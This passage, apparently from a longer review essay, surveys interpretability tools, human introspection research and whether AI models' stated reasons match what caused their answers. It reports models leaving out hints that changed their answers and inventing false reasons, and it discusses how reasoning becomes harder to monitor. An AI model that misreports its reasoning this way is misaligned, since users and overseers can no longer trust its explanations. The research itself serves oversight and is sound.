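Here *h* is an activation, *ĥ* is its reconstruction, and *h̄* is the average of all the activations. A perfect reconstructor scores 1, and one that always produces the average scores 0. Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 5) and (5, 3). Their average is (3, 4), and each lies at a squared distance of 5 from it. If the reconstructor produces (2, 5) and (4, 4), its squared errors are 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so the FVE is 1 − 1.5/5 = 0.7.

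The formula doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, and in some early runs they became garbled while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both copies on another model's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. In the main training, they also penalised the verbaliser for drifting from the style of these summaries. The FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

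To check for a private code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled them and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so most of the information the reconstructor used was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions capture something that affects what the model does. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model would normally follow with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. About half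 the time, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead, though some of the lines made little sense. Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on the rhyme.

The added numbers may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd one, and the model nearly always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common, although neither word names a number. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited state influences the choice, but object that the state could be a belief about the reward, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, since the edit would affect all three in the same way.

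### Picking out a state without describing it correctly

The descriptions contain many false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that does not appear in the passage. Claims are more reliable when they concern the general topic or recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as the FVE rose.

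One reason may be that a false detail can help the reconstructor if it is close to the truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from the descriptions and found that removing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one. Among false claims, removing one related to the passage hurt more than removing an unrelated one.

Šekrst and Geld conclude that the training rewards a text for picking out the right activation, whether or not it describes the activation correctly. They imagine a description that makes two claims, that the activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim, in which case the second could be true, false or missing without affecting the score. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a result that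 fits this. Chalnev, who developed a similar method independently, found that descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but did not take this to show that the descriptions were good.

The objection applies most strongly to claims about what the model is thinking, because anyone can check claims about the passage by reading it. The descriptions still have some value. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to judge an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age and the period of a book. For almost every wording of the question, the model did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The activations therefore seem to hold information that can be put into words but that the model does not report when asked directly.

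Bazzani and Mossing also found that a higher FVE does not always mean a more useful description. Reconstruction kept improving during training, but the descriptions became more informative at first and then less informative about a book's period and how the model had solved a maths problem. They suggest that details useful for rebuilding an activation had displaced details useful to a reader. Rewarding the verbaliser for true claims in a short final stage reduced false claims, but doing so throughout training made the descriptions vague.

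### Words a model is poised to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the parts of an activation that correspond to words the model might say, now or later in the text. If one number in an activation changes slightly, the activations in the final layer change too, and with them the score of every word the model could output. The Jacobian is the table of these rates of change. In a single context it reflects whatever the model happens to be doing there, so the researchers average it over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

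*J* = average of ∂(final activation, here or later) / ∂(activation at this layer)

Suppose that raising one number by 0.1 raises the score of "spider" by 0.3 in one context, 0.2 in another and 0.1 in a third. On average, the score rises by 2 for each unit increase in the number, so raising the number generally makes the model more likely to say "spider". If raising a number increases the score in some contexts and lowers it equally in others, its average effect is zero.

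The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, reads an activation by multiplying it by *J* and then applying the model's usual last step, which turns a final activation into a score for each token (a word or word fragment). Each token thus corresponds to a pattern in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues found that only about 25 of these patterns are noticeably present at once. They use the term J-space for the activations that a few of these patterns can combine to form.

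When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens detected "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time.

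The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what the same number of random patterns would explain. This limit depends on allowing only a few words at a time. The vocabulary contains more words than an activation has numbers, so an unrestricted mixture of word patterns could reproduce almost anything. The figure may also be too low, because the basic lens has no pattern for a concept that takes several tokens to name. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to extend the lens to such concepts.

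### What the model can do without them

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest word patterns at each position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. The model could still judge the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before. Its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell close to zero when they removed the patterns from the widest band of layers. It also became worse than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, at summarising, translating and writing sonnets. Its accuracy on school maths problems fell much less when it could write out its working.

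Anthropic's summary of the research lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that survive, but in the detailed results the model did much worse on trivia questions that it had to answer in its own words. So the division between abilities that need the J-space and those that don't is less clear than the summary suggests.

The division was clearer when the researchers gave the model different tasks with the same information. To break lines of text in the right places, a model has to track how many characters a line contains. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 simply continued a passage, it broke the lines at about the right length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not change where the lines ended. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared at 20 positions and the model answered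 46. The same swap changed its answer to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S. Results for 11 passages followed this pattern.

The line count therefore affects where the model breaks a line without entering the J-space, but it does enter the J-space when a question requires it. In Stich's terms, the count begins as something like a hidden rule of grammar and becomes more like a belief. The model can answer a question about the line's length in words, but those words played no part in the decision to break the line.

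The J-space can also contain information that a particular task doesn't depend on. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. After the researchers swapped it for "French", the model named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

Gurnee and colleagues named their paper after global workspace theory, which holds that specialised processes do most of the human brain's work separately and unconsciously, while a small selection of information becomes available to all of them, and so to speech. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache compare the J-space with this workspace. As neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, they are well placed to judge the resemblance but also have a stake in it. They find close parallels in the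 J-space's limited capacity, its link to verbal report and its availability for many tasks. They also find differences. The brain sustains its workspace through loops of activity, whereas a language model passes information through its layers in one direction for each word. The J-space also has no dedicated units, because its patterns overlap with others in the same neurons.

Dehaene and Naccache mention the addition case as a sign that what a model can report may be limited in the same way as human introspection, though they consider the evidence insufficient so far. Another calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, supports the comparison. The lens found 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5. These words give the result of each step but don't show how the model added 4 and 17, which is the kind of process the two paths for 36 + 59 describe.

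Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, according to the commentaries Anthropic collected from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues.

### Why both figures can be right

An invented example shows how the two figures can be true of the same activation. Suppose the activation is (3, 1) and the average activation is (0, 0). The first number represents the grammar and layout of the text, and the second represents the fact that the animal is a spider. The pattern for the word "spider" is (0, 1), so it captures 1² / (3² + 1²) = 10% of the variance.

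A verbaliser might write several sentences about the grammar and layout without mentioning the spider. The reconstructor might produce (2, 0) from these sentences. Its squared error is 1² + 1² = 2, so the text explains 1 − 2/10, or 80%, of the variance. Both figures are correct, but if the prompt asks how many legs the animal has, the answer depends on the second number, which the higher-scoring text leaves out.

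The real tools differ in similar ways. The verbaliser can write nearly 500 tokens about anything, including grammar and layout, and the reconstructor is a language model that can fill in what usually goes with the text described. The J-space figure comes from adding up about 25 fixed patterns, each for one token. In a forum comment on the research, Pranav Viswanath reports inserting one concept inside a model's J-space and another outside it. When asked, the model named only the concept inside, while a natural language autoencoder named both. This result is informal and used artificially inserted concepts, but it is consistent with the two tools covering different parts of an activation.

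The share of variance that part of a state carries is also a poor guide to how much that part affects the model's answers. When Gurnee and colleagues recorded the model's activation for a concept such as a sport, the J-space part carried only 6–7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of an item in a category and name it, and swapped its choice for another item. Swapping only the J-space part moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped only the rest.

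Conversely, a part of an activation can be prominent and easy to label but unnecessary for the decision. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Anna and Ben went to the shop, Ben gave a book to". Fifteen features that each responded strongly to a particular name explained 31% of the activation's variance at the point where the model chooses the name. After Munigety disabled all 15, the model still preferred the right name in 98% of the test sentences. The study covered only this one task in a very small model.

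A decision probably cannot be divided into shares. The answer 8, for example, depends entirely on the animal being a spider and also entirely on the question being about legs. Even a perfect description of one activation would leave out how the model's layers turn it into the next one, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not reveal the algorithms a model uses. It would be more useful to measure how often people who had read only the verbal description could predict the effect of an intervention, as a human counterpart to interchange intervention accuracy.

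### Patterns that match no human concept

Both tools produce words, so neither can show that everything in a network can be put into words. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) propose that language models may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call these distinctions xeno-representations. A distinction does not qualify just because a language lacks a word for it. English has no single word for *goluboy*, the Russian for lighter blue, but its speakers can see the colour and describe it. A model's failure to report something is not enough either.

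Their formal argument compares the number of possible properties with the number of possible descriptions. They treat a property of activations as the set of all activations that have it. Georg Cantor proved that any set has more subsets than members, and that the subsets of an infinite set can't all be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. All finite descriptions, whether in words, formulas or computer code, can be numbered this way. So if there are infinitely many possible activations, some of their properties have no finite description.

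The proof is sound, but it applies equally to the possible temperatures of a kettle, and no one takes that as evidence that physics leaves something out. Pierucci and colleagues say that most of these properties are arbitrary groupings of states that a model never uses. They add that a real network has only a finite number of states, because its numerical precision is limited. A network with three states would have 2³ = 8 properties, which are easy to list, but the list for a real network, though also finite, would be far too long to write down.

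Any distinction a network actually uses can be described more briefly by referring to the network's weights. For example, "the activations from which these weights go on to produce a refusal" is a finite description, because the weights are a finite list of numbers. But such a description may not give anyone a concept of what the activations have in common. Pierucci and colleagues agree that only experiments can show whether trained networks contain distinctions for which such a description gives no one that concept.

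They suggest looking for an internal pattern that researchers can find reliably and that changes the model's behaviour when researchers intervene on it, but for which every attempted label is weak or unstable. They imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception to a legal rule and a late branch in a computer program. "An expectation that turns out to be wrong" roughly describes all four, but the model might be tracking something more exact.

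Their best argument is that the way researchers search favours familiar concepts. Many methods begin with a human concept, such as refusal or flattery, and look for its counterpart inside the model. Others start from the model's own patterns, but researchers then favour the patterns they can label, as Meng and colleagues did when they chose features for training and testing. The fact that researchers mostly find familiar concepts is therefore weak evidence that there are no others.

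The 20–40% of the variance that natural language autoencoders miss could contain unfamiliar concepts, but it does not show that such concepts exist, because it could also consist of details that did not fit into a short text or that the verbaliser never learned to mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that some information may be "unverbalizable", such as a hidden trigger for bad behaviour that a model cannot state. Yet the trigger may be an ordinary phrase, which an investigator who found it could quote. Unstable labels are also inconclusive, because the right description may not have been found yet, as was the case with chick sexing before 1987.

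### Coining new words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argue that people should invent words for concepts that models have and people lack. To give a model a new word, they add an entry to its vocabulary and use examples to train only the numbers that represent that entry. One of their words controls the length of the model's answers, and another makes its answers more varied.

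In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt and other colleagues asked models to explain what their new words meant. They tested each explanation by putting it into a prompt in place of the word and checking whether it had the same effect. Some explanations contained what they call machine-only synonyms, which seem unrelated in meaning to people but had a similar effect on the model. An explanation can therefore pass this test without helping a person understand the word.

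Pierucci and colleagues could accept all of this. They distinguish designating a pattern from interpreting it, and a new word on its own only designates, as a code number does. But many scientific terms also started out as labels for something poorly understood. "Inductance" is useful to someone building a laser because physicists can say what increases it, what reduces it and what it implies for the length of a wire. If people learned to apply a coined word to new cases and to predict what happens when researchers strengthen or suppress the pattern it names, they would have a concept, unlike Brandom's parrot, which has only a word.

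The coined words tested so far mostly stand for things people already understood, such as short answers, flattery and mistakes. These tests show that models can learn new words for human concepts, which is easier than teaching people a concept that only a model has. The AlphaZero concepts, which grandmasters may have partly learned without names for them, are closer to that harder case.

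## Whether stated reasons match what produced the decision

Asking a network why it made a decision is much easier than using the special tools researchers need to put its internal states into words. But if stated reasons are often wrong, requiring one for every decision may achieve little. Psychologists studied how well people know their own reasons long before language models could be asked about theirs.

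### Stockings, photographs and a bank robber

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

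In another of their experiments, students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Some had memorised "ocean–moon", which was meant to make them think of Tide. Cues like this raised the share of students who gave the expected answer from 10% to 20%. The students explained, for example, that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. Some of these explanations may have been true, because about half of the students who gave the expected answer after a cue would probably have given it anyway, though the experiment cannot show which students these were.

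Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by working out what would plausibly cause such a choice, as an outsider would. Nisbett and Bellows (1977) tested this by having participants read about a woman applying for a job at a crisis centre. Some versions of her file included details such as her spilling coffee at the interview. Participants rated her, then said how much each detail had affected their ratings. Except when they rated her intelligence, their reports had little to do with the effects the researchers measured. But the reports closely matched the guesses of people who had never read the file.

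Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that studies like these tested people unfairly. Each participant saw only one version of the applicant, so none could compare an applicant who spilled coffee with one who didn't, as the researchers could. This helps explain why people give the wrong reasons, but it doesn't make those reasons more accurate.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found that people will give reasons for a choice they did not make. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman was more attractive. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% if those who later claimed to have suspected something are included. One man said he liked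 the woman's earrings, although the woman he had originally picked wore none.

This effect is called choice blindness. The researchers found that explanations of the swapped photographs were about as detailed, confident and emotional as those of real choices, so a listener could not have used those qualities to tell them apart. The effect does not show that people are wrong about their genuine choices, because the trick misled them about what they had chosen.

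Putting something into words can also affect a later decision. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) showed people a video of a bank robbery. Twenty minutes later, some spent five minutes describing the robber's face while others did an unrelated task. Of those who had described him, 38% then picked him out of eight photographs, compared with 64% of the others. The researchers called this verbal overshadowing.

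In 2014 dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment from plans registered in advance. Across 22 laboratories that kept the original timing, describing the face lowered correct identifications by 16 percentage points. Across 31 laboratories where people described the face straight after the video and then waited 20 minutes, the drop was 4 points. So the effect is real but depends on timing. The robber was in every line-up, so the drop could reflect either poorer memory or greater reluctance to pick anyone.

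### Thinking aloud

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that people can accurately report what they are attending to while they think. Someone who multiplies 24 by 36 in her head can say "4 times 36 is 144" when she gets there, because she needs the 144 for the next step. If someone asks her a week later why she began with the 4, she may have to guess. On this account, the shoppers could not report the effect of position because they had never attended to it. People also have few intermediate steps to report when they recognise a face at a glance.

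Later evidence supports this distinction. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined 94 studies with almost 3,500 participants and found that simply thinking aloud made practically no difference to how well people did a task, but asking them to explain or describe their thinking changed their performance. Asking people for reasons may therefore alter their decisions in a way that thinking aloud does not.

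### Hints that change a model's answer

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, resembles thinking aloud, because the model uses what it has already written to produce what comes next.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much such reasoning leaves out. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the options. When the hint made a model switch to that option, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in these tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a lack of space was probably not the cause. When training led models to exploit hints more often, their reasoning mentioned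 doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, another that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and another that it came from an answer key obtained without permission. The score was

faithfulness rate = (changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all answers changed to the hinted option)

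Across 10,276 answers changed by a hint, models acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time on average, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79% of the cases where it changed their answer, the professor's opinion in 54%, and their own supposed earlier answer in 36%. The number of weights a model uses at once was a poor guide to how often it acknowledged the hints.

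These figures depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young's main judge, another language model, decided whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second procedure accepted any matching keyword and passed only the remaining cases to a panel of models. It gave an average acknowledgment rate of 82.6%, and raised the rate for the professor's opinion from 54% to 97%. But a model may well mention the professor without saying that his opinion determined its answer.

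The rise from 25% and 39% to almost 70% is therefore poor evidence that newer models are more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies and scored 75% in Young's. Young suggests it scored higher there because the hints were more explicit, the judge was more generous and the model may have been updated.

The final answers, which users see, mentioned hints much less often than the reasoning did. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint in 87.5% of cases, and the final answer mentioned it in 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. A simpler possibility is that training taught them to write answers about the question and leave out the working. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

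### Is leaving out a cause the same as getting it wrong?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that these tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A short text has to leave out most of what happens inside a network, so omitting a hint does not make the rest false.

They took reasoning that had failed the hint test and replaced all of it with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning must have contributed to the original answer. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one small model with one type of hint. They also found that a hint can change the reasoning without appearing in it, and that the changed reasoning then helps to change the answer. This is good evidence that the text can be part of the mechanism that produces an answer, but it can be so without accurately describing how the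 model reached that answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also asked how often at least one of several attempts would mention the hint. If *c* out of *n* sampled responses mention it, the chance that at least one of *k* responses drawn from them does so is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With the professor's hint, this chance came close to 90% for one model at *k* = 16 but stayed below 50% for the other two. With hints in the form of black squares or hidden data about the question, extra attempts made little difference.

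They take the increase with the professor's hint as a sign that the explanations were incomplete rather than unfaithful. But whenever some responses mention the hint and others don't, the formula gives a higher chance of at least one mention with more attempts. If 10 out of 100 responses mention it, that chance is 10% for one response and 84% for 16. A person who receives one explanation has only a 10% chance of hearing about the hint.

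Leaving something out is different from saying something false, but some omissions matter more than others. The two versions of each question differ only in the hint. If someone asks why the model chose B with the hint and C without it, the hint is the explanation under Lipton's Difference Condition. Reasoning that omits the hint may be accurate in every other respect and still not answer that question.

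Models sometimes give a false reason as well as omitting the real one. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, ran the closest equivalent to the experiment with the swapped photographs. They asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which nearly always included Einstein. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning, written as if by the model, that gave a reason to leave him out. The reason was either extreme (hatred of humans) or plausible (pseudoscientific groups had exploited his name). Afterwards they asked the model why it had not mentioned Einstein.

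| Model | Left the item out (extreme reason) | Gave that reason when asked | Left the item out (plausible reason) | Gave that reason when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.6% | 5.1% | 56.4% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 91.9% | 17.9% | 92.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.2% | 1.0% | 86.1% | 14.2% |

When the models did not give the inserted reason, they typically invented another, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. Hao and colleagues report asking the question for all 30,000 responses, including those that had kept the item, so some of the rates may be too low. If they did ask it every time, and DeepSeek-R1 never gave the plausible reason when its list still included Einstein or another expected item, its rate among the lists that left the item out would be 63% rather than 35%. The same correction would raise its rate for extreme reasons only to 7%.

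The people holding the wrong photograph had no record of their original choice to check, but at least one of the models' replies described the inserted sentence accurately. The models also gave plausible reasons much more often than hateful ones. This suggests that they were not simply unable to find the cause, and that training may have made them unlikely to repeat an offensive one. Hao and colleagues found that internal patterns associated with flattery and deception were strongly active during the false explanations, which fits this reading but does not show that those patterns produced the explanations.

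### Reasoning that models do not write down

Ericsson and Simon's argument applies best to models that need to write down their steps. A model that can do the steps internally may answer correctly with little or no written reasoning, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with 36 + 59.

Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied what makes this more likely. Their report, from OpenAI, links better unwritten reasoning to some changes in a model's design and to lower perplexity before the final stages of training. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text:

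perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σᵢ log *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th of the *N* tokens that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives each a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers further evidence and also finds a strong correlation between perplexity and the ability to reason without writing anything down.

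Training a language model to predict text lowers its perplexity, so ordinary progress seems to make written reasoning less necessary. Wang and colleagues also found that later training, and training on text written by other models, can make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning contains. They say that a model's ability to work without written reasoning and its ability to control that reasoning are both imperfect measures of how much a reader can learn from it, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor this way. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) likewise warns that visible reasoning is becoming less informative about what models do.

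Written reasoning is still useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes monitoring it as potentially far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and final output. Training may also slow or reverse the decline in monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that trains models to keep information about their eventual output in their reasoning. The method restored much of the monitorability that the researchers had deliberately degraded in some models, and made the behaviour of undamaged models easier to predict on three tests.

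### Training models to explain themselves

Researchers can also train a model to describe its own workings. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, first used interpretability methods to obtain the correct answers to three kinds of question:

- What kind of text activates a given feature?
- If an internal state from "Rome is the capital of" replaces the matching state in "Paris is the capital of", does the model's output change, and to what?
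- If someone removes a hint from a multiple-choice question, does the model's answer change, and to what?

In a study first released in November 2025, they trained copies of a model to answer these questions about the original, then tested the copies on new cases. They also trained other models to answer the same questions. Comparing the copies with the other models parallels Nisbett and Bellows's comparison of participants with outsiders.

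Qwen3-8B learned to explain itself better than Llama-3.1-8B learned to explain Qwen3-8B. On questions about replacing an internal state, Qwen3-8B gave an entirely correct answer 64.0% of the time and Llama 54.1%. On questions about removing a hint, the figures were 83.4% and 58.1%. Without training, Qwen3-8B scored only 5.0% and 8.9% on the two kinds of question. Simply asking a model for an explanation can therefore lead us to greatly underestimate what it could learn to report. But much of what it learns may be available to an outsider, since Llama answered more than half of the questions of each kind correctly.

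Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that the advantage of self-explanation follows from the models' architecture. A model already processes information in its own internal format, while another model has to learn to translate that format. The results of Li and colleagues support this. Llama-3-8B described the features of its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, about as well as Llama-3.1-8B did, with scores of 77.0 and 76.2 out of 100. Qwen3-8B, whose internal format is less similar, scored 70.3. A much larger Llama model scored 63.9, which rose to 74.1 once the researchers trained a translation between the two formats.

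Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model's report must depend on internal states that an observer could not work out from the input, and the model must represent those states as its own rather than merely react to them. A model that outputs "something altered my activations" whenever the total size of its activations passes a threshold could detect alterations reliably without representing them as alterations.

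Singh and colleagues used the same reasoning to reexamine an Anthropic experiment in which researchers added a pattern representing a concept to a Claude model's activations, and the model sometimes reported that something had happened. In tests on other models, they added a third condition, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but did not alter its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported that someone had altered their internal states in this condition too. Even when the models could answer that the prompt was responsible, they failed to distinguish this condition from the one with altered activations. The models may have detected only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude model itself.

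A report could fail the second condition and still be a faithful explanation. A bank's customer needs to know whether her debt caused the refusal, not whether the model represents its states as its own. The architectural objection therefore limits what we can conclude about introspection from the results more than it limits the use of trained explanations. But how a model arrives at its report matters. For the hint questions, Qwen3-8B could work out how it would answer without the hint and compare the two answers. That would predict its behaviour well without describing how the hint had affected it.

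Singh and colleagues discuss a study by Plunkett and others that resembles the one about the job applicant but is better controlled. The researchers trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between options such as flats and holidays on behalf of 100 invented people. They randomly set how much each person cared about five attributes, and the training examples showed only the resulting choices. When the two models were later asked how much each attribute mattered, their reports correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Further training in accurate reporting raised the correlations to about 0.75 for new kinds of choice. Models that had not been trained on the choices could not guess the weights (correlations of 0.10 and −0.01), unlike the outsiders in Nisbett and Bellows's study, whose guesses matched the participants' reports.

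The models may have stored facts about their learned preferences and based their reports on those facts, instead of observing a decision as they made it. Even so, the reports contained information that could not have come from common sense.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

A detailed, confident reason is weak evidence of what caused a decision, whether it comes from a person or a model. A report of the steps behind an answer is more trustworthy if the person or model had to put those steps into words to reach it. An outsider's guess is a useful baseline, because a self-report that is no more accurate than the guess gives little sign of special access to the decision's causes.

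A particular reason is easier to check in a network than in a person. The researchers in the stocking study could show that position affected the group, but they could not make one shopper forget her choice and choose again from a different arrangement. Researchers can restore a network to the same state, change only the hint and see whether the answer changes, though they may need several runs if the model picks its words partly at random. If a network named Tide after reading "ocean–moon", they could run it again without those words to help show whether it would have named Tide anyway.

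Researchers can also look inside the network for the process that a report describes, as they did for the account of carrying the 1. They can then intervene on it, for example by swapping patterns in the J-space. Singh and colleagues point out that psychologists have to infer how people monitor themselves largely from behaviour, whereas researchers can observe every step of a language model's computation. Researchers may still miss a cause they did not think to test, but they can catch many false reasons that would go unnoticed in a person. Li and colleagues used confirmed results to train better self-reports, though they say that someone should still check the reports by more rigorous methods in high-stakes cases.

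Investigators can check a network's stated reasons in ways they cannot check a human official's, though whether it is fair to demand such checks only of networks is a question about accountability. These checks help only people with enough access to the model. Hao and colleagues had to leave out commercial models because those models' reasoning was not public. A refused loan applicant usually cannot rerun the bank's model or examine its activations. Unless the bank or an independent auditor does this for her, she has little more to go on than if a loan officer had given her the reason.

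## Whether accountability requires stated reasons

Scientists may come to understand a network through diagrams, interventions or well-chosen examples, without putting everything they learn into words. Someone refused a loan has the more practical question of what the bank owes her. Banks and hospitals might have a duty to give stated reasons even if science could do without them. A bank might meet that duty with an account far too simple to interest a scientist.

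### What people can do with reasons

Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), bases a duty to explain decisions on people's interest in informed self-advocacy, which is the ability to represent their interests to the institutions that make decisions about them and to pursue those interests within the institutions' rules. An applicant who knows that the bank refused her because of her debt can dispute the decision, or pay off part of the debt before she applies again. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, likewise notes that opaque systems make it harder for people to contest a decision, seek a remedy or get a better result next time.

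This argument applies to any institution that hides its reasons, whether or not it uses a deep network. A bank might keep a simple formula secret, publish one that only a statistician could read, or use a network that its own engineers do not understand. The applicant is equally unable to understand the decision in all three cases. The bank could fix the first two problems now, but the third requires new research.

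Stating reasons also has a drawback, because people can use them to improve their scores without becoming better risks. For instance, if a bank lowers applicants' scores for having many credit cards, an applicant can raise hers by cancelling two cards while owing as much as before. This is a strong argument for keeping reasons secret in fraud detection, but a weaker one in lending, where many of the changes that raise a score, such as repaying debt, are ones the lender wants.

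### Explaining a decision by aims and beliefs

Officials usually explain their decisions by what they wanted and believed. Zerilli argues that this everyday kind of explanation is often enough for judging an automated decision too. He imagines a town council that bans tall buildings. Residents would find it more useful to hear that the council wanted to protect nearby parks, and believed tall buildings would spoil them, than to see scans of every councillor's brain.

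Zerilli borrows the intentional stance from the philosopher Daniel Dennett: predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A chess program is much easier to predict this way than by following its code. Zerilli asks only that the explanation be brief and that it track the system's behaviour, so that people can use it to predict outputs for new inputs. He doesn't claim that machines literally have beliefs. In one of his examples, a network labels a picture "wolf" because it "believes" that snow in the background indicates a wolf. Anyone can see that this is a bad reason without knowing anything about the network's layers.

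The weakest part of the proposal is that the explanation need not match the network's inner workings as long as it predicts well. Zerilli considers a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending from their age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race. He says an explanation that cited race would be somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicted the scores accurately. It could alert people to discrimination, but a prisoner who wanted to correct his file would need to know that the tool had used his criminal record, because the mistake might be there.

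Zerilli also assumes that the systems he discusses, which are trained on labelled examples to make one kind of prediction, are too simple to have deceptive motives. This is reasonable for a system that scores loan applications, but not for language models, which can be influenced by a hint and then leave it out of their stated reasoning. He asks only that explanations of networks predict decisions as well as officials' explanations do, which may be a low standard, given how often people are wrong about their own reasons.

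Fleisher defends simplified explanations on different grounds. Tools such as LIME fit a simple model to a complicated one, and critics call the results rationalisations, since the simple model works differently and sometimes gives a different answer. Fleisher replies that scientists learn a great deal from idealised models that misrepresent their subject, so a simple model of a network can also provide real understanding. But a physicist who ignores friction usually knows when it matters, whereas a refused applicant has no way to tell whether the simple model and the network give different answers in her case.

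### What European law requires

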